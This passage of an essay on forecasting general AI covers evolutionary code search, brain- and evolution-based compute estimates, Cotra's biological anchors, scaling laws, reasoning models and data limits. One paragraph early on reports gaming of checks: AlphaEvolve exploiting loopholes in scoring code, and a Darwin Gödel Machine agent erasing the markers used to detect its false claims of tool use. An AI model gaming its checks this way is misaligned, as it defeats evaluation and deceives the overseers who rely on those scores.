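None of these experiments repeats what evolution did, because natural selection began without knowledge, whereas AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use language models trained on human writing and code. The experiments are evidence that using existing knowledge to choose variations makes evolutionary search far more efficient, as the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires. But they cannot show that evolutionary search would find intelligence without human knowledge.

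People also decide what counts as success. AlphaEvolve's developers say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic scoring program. A computer can quickly check how many multiplications a method uses, but a business strategy or a new scientific theory is harder to score. Selecting only for fast matrix multiplication does not favor agents that can also negotiate a contract. The Darwin Gödel Machine's test is broader, since programming involves many skills, and its designers used coding ability as a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent. *Hyperagents* relied less on that assumption, but people still chose the tasks and the scoring.

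A search can also exploit mistakes in its test. When Terence Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it exploited loopholes in their scoring code, such as overly generous allowances for rounding error. In one trial of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that their software used to detect the false claims. Natural selection has similar loopholes and no designer to correct them. For example, a parasite can prosper by losing organs that its host makes unnecessary.

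A system that invented its own tests would avoid some of these limits, but it would need a way to tell worthwhile tasks from pointless ones. Zhang, Clune and colleagues have used language models to judge which new tasks people would find interesting. This method replaces a hand-written test with preferences learned from human writing, so people still supply the standard indirectly.

Selecting for long-term autonomy takes an especially large amount of running time. If each candidate needed a month-long trial to show that it could manage a project unaided, testing 10,000 candidates would take more than 800 years in total, although many trials could run at once. Shorter tests might select agents that do well for an hour but fail in the second week.

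## Estimating the computing power needed from brains and evolution

Whether anyone can train or evolve a general learner depends partly on how much computation it takes. Nobody has yet done it on a computer, but nature has produced human intelligence, and since the 1970s forecasters have tried to count the operations involved. Their argument has this form:

1. Producing human intelligence took nature roughly a certain amount of computation.
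2. Engineers will need about as much, or some multiple of it.
3. If computing power keeps growing, that amount will become affordable by a certain year.
4. Therefore engineers will probably build a human-level machine around that year.

The conclusion about timing holds only if computing power is the main thing missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, believed that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that researchers lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was then trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of images. His machine could not do even that in real time, so he concluded that matching a whole nervous system was far out of reach.

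### The speed of one brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

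Scaling up from the retina is the doubtful step. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a lower figure, 10^13. He checked the higher figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that share of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured the share.

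In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 and machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach 10^14 instructions a second in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he gives 2050 as the date by which robots with such computers would start to rival human intelligence.

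The most thorough estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) relies mainly on counting events in the brain. Signals cross synapses perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Like Moravec, Carlsmith also scaled up from the computing power needed to imitate parts of the brain, but he gave those results less weight. He only briefly discussed estimates based on the brain's communication capacity.

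Carlsmith used physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature uses at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this reasoning airtight, though he found arguments of this kind persuasive.

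Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for brain emulation go much higher because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, while Carlsmith estimates only the computing power needed to do the same tasks equally well. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts.

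### A lifetime of learning

Training a system takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A forecast therefore has to include the computation needed to train a system as well as to run it.

A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time. The table compares this with estimates for four AI systems. The figure for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, comes from Ajeya Cotra's work on biological anchors, and the others come from the research organisation Epoch. These estimates are rough, because companies often keep the details of their training runs secret.

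| System | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

If Carlsmith's range for the brain is right, a human brain's computation over a lifetime could total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training exceeded the top of that range. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but made elementary mistakes. GPT-4 wrote working programs and did well in professional examinations, but it lost track of what it was doing in long tasks and could not retain what it learned from them. A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough to match human autonomy with the methods developers were using.

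That result does not show that a better method would need more than 10^24 FLOP, since brains use about that much. But a child inherits structure from evolution and needs much less data. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates that a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3, and that AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

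### Replaying evolution

If engineers also had to find the structure that children inherit, they might have to repeat some of evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost of simulating every nervous system in evolution's history. They count 10^19 living insects with about 10^5 neurons each, for a total of 10^24, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. To fit a billion years into one year, a computer would have to run them a billion times faster than life, so the speed required is

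10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

The cost per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

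Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top matches their inputs, but the bottom appears to be a slip, because the cheapest models they describe give 10^34. The correction affects their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest computer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they expected computing power to grow tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would reach 10^31 in about 100 years and 10^34 in about 120.

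Cotra calculated evolution's total computation differently. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum is a speed. Multiplying it by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's.

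The agreement is less useful than it looks, because engineers would not repeat evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. Dividing the corrected minimum by 10^25 leaves 10^9 FLOP/s, which an ordinary phone exceeds, while dividing the maximum by 10^5 leaves 10^39 FLOP/s. The estimate also leaves out the cost of simulating bodies and surroundings, and it assumes that evolution did not get lucky.

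### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra combined estimates based on the brain, a human lifetime and evolution into a single forecast of "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological anchors to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

Three of the anchors assume a neural network that runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient. They differ in the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience the network must go through before the training method can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a business might require months of experience for each lesson. Training cost is the product of three numbers:

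FLOP per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

If training takes 10^14 lessons of a year each, the total is 10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^37 FLOP, near Cotra's median for long horizons.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as growing up, with an allowance for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
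| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much as all of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because machines needed so much more data than people. She also reasoned that if so little computation were enough, a rich company would probably have built a transformative system already. She considered the medium horizon most likely because researchers could probably break long tasks into shorter lessons.

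These weights are judgements, and Cotra says others could reasonably choose differently. Averaging rival theories does not make any of them better supported, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that the economist David Roodman, reviewing a draft, mainly criticised this "ecumenical" approach.

Cotra then projected how fast training would become cheaper and how much companies would spend on it, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040. She had come to think that a system able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up everything else, and that such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research that year at 10%, according to an automatically generated summary on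 the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished it. Within a few months, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* on the same blog, she called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

### The forecasts against events

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. By 2025 a $1,000 graphics card could perform on the order of 10^14 simple arithmetic operations a second. But Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, roughly 6,000 times the 16 billion or so bytes on such a card. Kurzweil was too optimistic about price. By Carlsmith's figures, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil expected.

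Neither forecaster's hardware produced a human-level machine by itself, because someone still had to create the software. Moravec partly foresaw how this would be done. He expected large central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and copy the results into many machines. He did not expect anyone to devote a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to making one artificial human, but companies now spend far more than that on a single training run because one trained model can serve millions of users.

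Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so they need adjusting before they can be compared with recent systems. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP, but about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low, and the others remain untested.

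Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, goes further and treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out, because systems could by then do most tasks that take people seconds, and were moving from tasks that take hours towards tasks that take a day, without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon refers to how often a system gets feedback in training, not to the length of the tasks it can do once trained. A network trained with feedback every few seconds might still manage a day's work, so the anchor can't be ruled out until someone trains a system with as much effective compute as the anchor estimates is needed.

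The retrospective is more convincing about why Cotra's date now looks late. She expected effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. The figure from later data is 10.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the slower rate and 140,000-fold at the faster one. Starting from GPT-3, a project that needed 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would become possible after about 19 years at the slower rate and 10 at the faster one. Cotra's date was later than even the slower rate implies because she expected growth to slow.

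Most of Cotra's error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on that goal directly. Astral Codex Ten points out that efficiency improves more slowly on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than at the frontier. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended heavily on a few rough guesses, and named her estimate of algorithmic progress as one of them.

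Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a median of 2043. With measured growth rates in place of the old assumptions, his model gives 2030. Nobody can yet say whether 2030 is closer to the truth than 2050, because the amount of computation required is still a guess. Cotra's definition is also demanding. A transformative system would have to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and nothing close to that has happened.

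### Whether nature's computation is a guide to engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers work differently, so the amount of a resource that one uses is a poor guide to how much the other will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should have arrived when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected some new idea to change how much computation AGI requires, by an amount that no study of brains could predict.

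He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years ahead. In 2020, Cotra had forecast it for 2050. Moravec's record gives some support to the suspicion that the predicted dates keep receding. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the hardware in about ten years, and by the end of the decade he was saying about twenty. But from the mid-1980s until 2004, his date for affordable hardware stayed between 2020 and 2030.

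Defenders reply that the anchors need only set loose limits. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that even if one doubts Cotra's details, AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the human brain within about a decade, and even the most expensive anchors would probably become affordable this century. If the computing power available grows through nearly the whole range of plausible requirements in a few decades, it has a good chance of passing the true requirement in that time.

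This is a reasonable defence of a wide range of dates, but the limits are less certain than they seem. A better algorithm could need much less computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. Evolution's total computation is enough only if engineers can search at least as well as evolution did, in environments that select for the right abilities. So the anchors help someone spread their probabilities across many years, but give little reason to favour any particular one.

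Yudkowsky's prediction has also held up only in part. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new idea had overturned the measurements by early 2026, although from 2024 developers improved results by letting models compute for longer before answering. But Yudkowsky also argued that transformative AI would probably arrive before 2050 even if current methods proved too slow, because researchers would then look for others. Rapid progress with current methods fits that part of his view.

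### Growth, and what could slow it

Genewein and colleagues estimate the current growth of effective compute from three trends. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to ten times a year. They warn that every factor is uncertain, and cite a newer estimate of six for algorithms, which would double the total rate. If growth of ten times a year continued for a decade, effective compute would increase ten-billion-fold.

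At that rate, errors in estimating nature's computation have little effect on the forecast date. If an estimate of the computing power needed is a thousand times too low, the forecast will be three years too early. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, which would take 13 years to cross. The forecast then depends mainly on how long the growth lasts.

Growth in spending will probably slow first. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $9.5 trillion in ten years, roughly 8% of what the world now produces in a year. If spending stayed flat, the other two trends would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, or by about 3 million over ten years instead of 10 billion. Algorithms might also improve more slowly if researchers could not afford larger experiments.

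Energy is the clearest physical limit. Leading AI chips perform about 10^12 FLOP per joule, and the world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year. At that efficiency, a training run of 10^31 FLOP would use as much energy as the world uses in about six days, and a run of 10^34 FLOP would use about 17 years' worth. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP would require more than a hundred million years' worth. Only much more efficient chips and algorithms could make the higher anchors feasible. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints.

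Predictions that chips would stop improving have often been wrong. Moravec describes engineers warning in the mid-1970s that components three micrometres across were near the limit, and similar warnings in 1996, but the industry found ways around each obstacle. That record is a reason to doubt any particular end date, but not to expect endless growth. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue without major obstacles until 2030, but that current methods could also reach their limits by then. Governments could slow growth sooner, since chip factories are few, expensive and easy to find.

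Some forecasters have stopped using biology to estimate the computing power needed. The AI Futures Project still projects effective compute, but it estimates how much an automated programmer would need from the length of the coding tasks that existing systems can complete.

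## Larger networks trained on more data

Computing power is useful only to someone with a method for turning it into ability. According to the scaling hypothesis, developers already have one: train a neural network to predict text, then do it again with a larger network, more text and more computation. The argument has this form:

1. A network's prediction error falls predictably as its size, data and training computation grow.
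2. Predicting human writing very accurately requires a model of what people write about, including physical events, other people's motives and chains of reasoning.
3. A network with such a model can do a very wide range of mental tasks.
4. Therefore developers can reach general ability by enlarging networks of a kind they already know how to train.

Researchers have measured prediction error falling across hundreds of training runs. The step from low error to a model of the world, and from there to general ability, is an inference. If the argument is sound, it supports the claim that general machine learners can match or surpass human autonomy, but predicting when also requires a forecast of how fast the networks will grow.

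### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues for relying on computation, based on 70 years of AI research. He finds the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from people who instead apply far more computation to search or learning.

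In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. The same happened in image recognition, which Clune also used as an example. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on human knowledge because computing power hardly changes during one project, although its price falls exponentially over a slightly longer period.

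Sutton chose the cases himself, and some are less clear than he suggests. Sublime (2024) points out in *The AI Race* that the chess computer Deep Blue drew on 700,000 grandmaster games and a store of chess endings. Sutton accepts that convolutional networks also have a built-in assumption about images. The history therefore supports building in little knowledge rather than none. It also gives only qualified support to language models. Sutton wants agents that can discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a network trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered.

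### The scaling laws

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss, which penalizes poor predictions, is −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 2 means the network typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers measured how this loss changes with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When data and computation were plentiful, the loss followed

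L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The loss followed similar curves for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for well-spent computation, with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 11%.

The network's shape mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. They trained the networks on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher on these texts by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the loss on web pages fell.

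Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computation to make their network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that network size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same computation to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, over seven points more than Gopher.

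Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted parameters and computation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes a large part of it to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result, corrected three details of how that group had counted computation and tuned training, and then got excellent agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues.

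Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The other terms are the cost of having a finite network and the cost of training it on finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again:

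| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The original team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with the team's other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the figure of 20 held under every interpretation.

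With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

and a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.886

Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP, so the larger model needs 100 times the computation. Its loss is only 4.4% lower, but the part of the loss above the floor E is 56% lower. The typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. This gain compounds with each token, so the larger model would typically give a passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10^38 times as high.

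The best test of a scaling law is a prediction made in advance. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. But Genewein and colleagues caution that scaling laws are reliable only over a limited range, and that simple ones sometimes break down.

### What accurate prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. His example was a detective novel that stops just as the detective is about to name the criminal. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the clues. A network that reliably predicted such names in novels it had never seen would have to do something similar.

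Most tokens, however, are much easier to predict than the name of a murderer. A network can predict many of them from grammar and common phrases, so it could lower its average loss considerably without learning to reason. Gwern Branwen answered this objection in 2020 by arguing that networks learn the easy patterns first, after which the remaining loss comes increasingly from things that are hard to predict without understanding. This is plausible, but the scaling laws do not show what the remaining loss consists of, or how much of it a network can remove by memorising more facts.

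Small experiments have tested whether networks that learn to predict sequences also learn a model of the world behind them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal there. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on taxi routes through New York. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and it did much worse when the researchers introduced detours. Learning to predict can therefore produce a model of the world, but a network may predict well even when its model is badly wrong.

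A 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) raises a different doubt. Writers leave out mundane knowledge that they assume readers share, and the report's chapter on robots argues that an agent can get it only by interacting with the world. But a very large collection of text probably reveals much of this knowledge indirectly, since some writers mention, for example, that wet floors are slippery. Physical skills are harder to learn from text.

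### Sudden gains from a smooth curve

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did hardly better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Such jumps seem to conflict with the smooth fall in loss as models grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues attributed many of the jumps to how researchers score the tasks.

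Suppose that an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the score is the accuracy on each digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each digit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, steady improvement on single digits produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct digit would remove the jump. But some real tasks, such as long projects, can also fail because of one uncorrected mistake, so an agent could become useful for them quite abruptly.

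Gains are also uneven because the loss is an average over all text, and the average can be low even when a model fails completely in rare cases, as in Li and Teng's proof. So a developer can forecast the next model's loss quite accurately without knowing which new things it will be able to do.

### Spending computation on each answer

A transformer uses roughly two FLOP per parameter for every token it produces, so a model the size of Chinchilla uses about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP for a 100-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 500 times as much. Writing out its reasoning lets it divide a problem into steps, use earlier results in later ones and go back over mistakes.

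OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to make good use of intermediate reasoning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring program raised it to 93%. OpenAI found that accuracy rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer.

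This gave developers a second way to use computation just as the first was becoming very expensive. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and described as its largest model yet, solved 37% of the problems on the same exam. The much smaller o3-mini, which reasoned at length before answering, solved 87%. But users pay for longer reasoning every time they use it, whereas training is a one-time expense for the developer. Generating many answers helps only if there is a way to pick out a good one, which is easier in mathematics than in, say, hiring.

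### The supply of text

The correction to the scaling laws made data a more urgent problem. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a developer with 10,000 times the computation would need only about 12 times as much text, but Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 100 times.

Developers now use far more text than that. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers do this because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one.

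In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, some 50 times the computation used for Grok 4. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase takes roughly three years.

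Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that text repeated up to four times was nearly as useful as new text, but further repetition soon stopped helping. Images and video add material, though much of it may do little to improve reasoning.

The more important question is whether models can produce useful training data themselves. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model learns only from the output of the one before it, rare facts and expressions disappear, and after several generations the output becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this collapse did not occur if developers added the synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing it. Even so, a model that rewrites what it has learned adds no new information about the world. New information can come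 from checking its output. If a model proposes 1,000 solutions to a programming problem and a computer runs them all, the ones that work are new evidence about how to program.

Genewein and colleagues think data that systems generate by acting, in simulations or in the real world, may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. As with evolutionary search, this works best where a computer can easily check the results. A shortage of text would therefore rule out the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, that more human writing is enough, before it stopped progress in general.

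### Diminishing returns

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) objects that continued scaling needs exponentially greater resources. The corrected formula supports this. Each halving of the part of the loss above the floor takes about 50 times as much computation, so four halvings take about six million times as much.

Supporters of scaling accept that each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources used. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He argued that the investment still makes sense because the economic value of each equal step rises steeply. A system that can finish a week's work alone may be worth far more than seven times as much as one that needs help every day.

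Nobody knows how to convert loss into ability, so the formula cannot settle the dispute. Genewein and colleagues argue that if computing grows exponentially, ability will grow only steadily if each equal gain requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, but exponentially if ability is proportional to effective compute. They consider a definite answer impossible at present, though they note that scores on many tests have recently risen at an accelerating rate. The floor is also uncertain. The two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12, which is most of the gap between Chinchilla and an ideal predictor under the corrected formula.

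### Unreliable generalisation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only to cases close to their training data. In one of his early experiments, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still put 0 at the end. A person would infer the rule "copy the number", but the network's last output unit had only been trained to produce 0. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit rules and symbols alongside learned networks. On his view, more data hides the weakness by making unfamiliar cases rarer, but does not remove it.

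Sublime finds the same weakness in AlphaStar. An early version that beat professional StarCraft II players could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it had trained on, while even a human beginner can switch maps. DeepMind's later version played all three sides at the level of the best human players, but it used a separately trained network for each.

Marcus also cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, as support. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, and accuracy collapsed as they added discs. Critics replied that the shortest solution doubles in length with each extra disc, so the models were hitting limits on how much they could write. They also pointed out that several models could write a correct program for the puzzle. Marcus answered that a general intelligence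 should be able to follow a simple procedure reliably.

More recent results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks only recombine familiar material. Genewein and colleagues list achievements from 2026 that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Software can catch many of the errors in both tasks, so these results are weaker evidence about reliability on tasks without such checks. The systems also often run ordinary programs as tools. Marcus can count those programs as the symbolic component he recommended, but a defender of scaling can reply that the network learned when to use them.

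### What researchers and laboratories expect

AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with company leaders' forecasts and quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

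The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. About two-thirds of the participants came from universities. Participants also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. The survey took place before most of the progress in reasoning models. The question was also about whether scaling is sufficient, so someone who expected one more good idea to lead to AGI within five years could answer "unlikely", as could someone who thought AGI was a century away.

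Sutskever had been one of scaling's strongest advocates, but his emphasis changed. In December 2024 he told a conference that training on ever more internet text would come to an end, because "we have but one internet". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He compared current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and who will probably do worse in a later career than a talented student who practised for 100. He expected scaling to keep producing improvements but thought that models would still lack something important, the human ability to generalise from little experience. He nevertheless forecast a machine that learns as well as a person in only 5 to 20 years.

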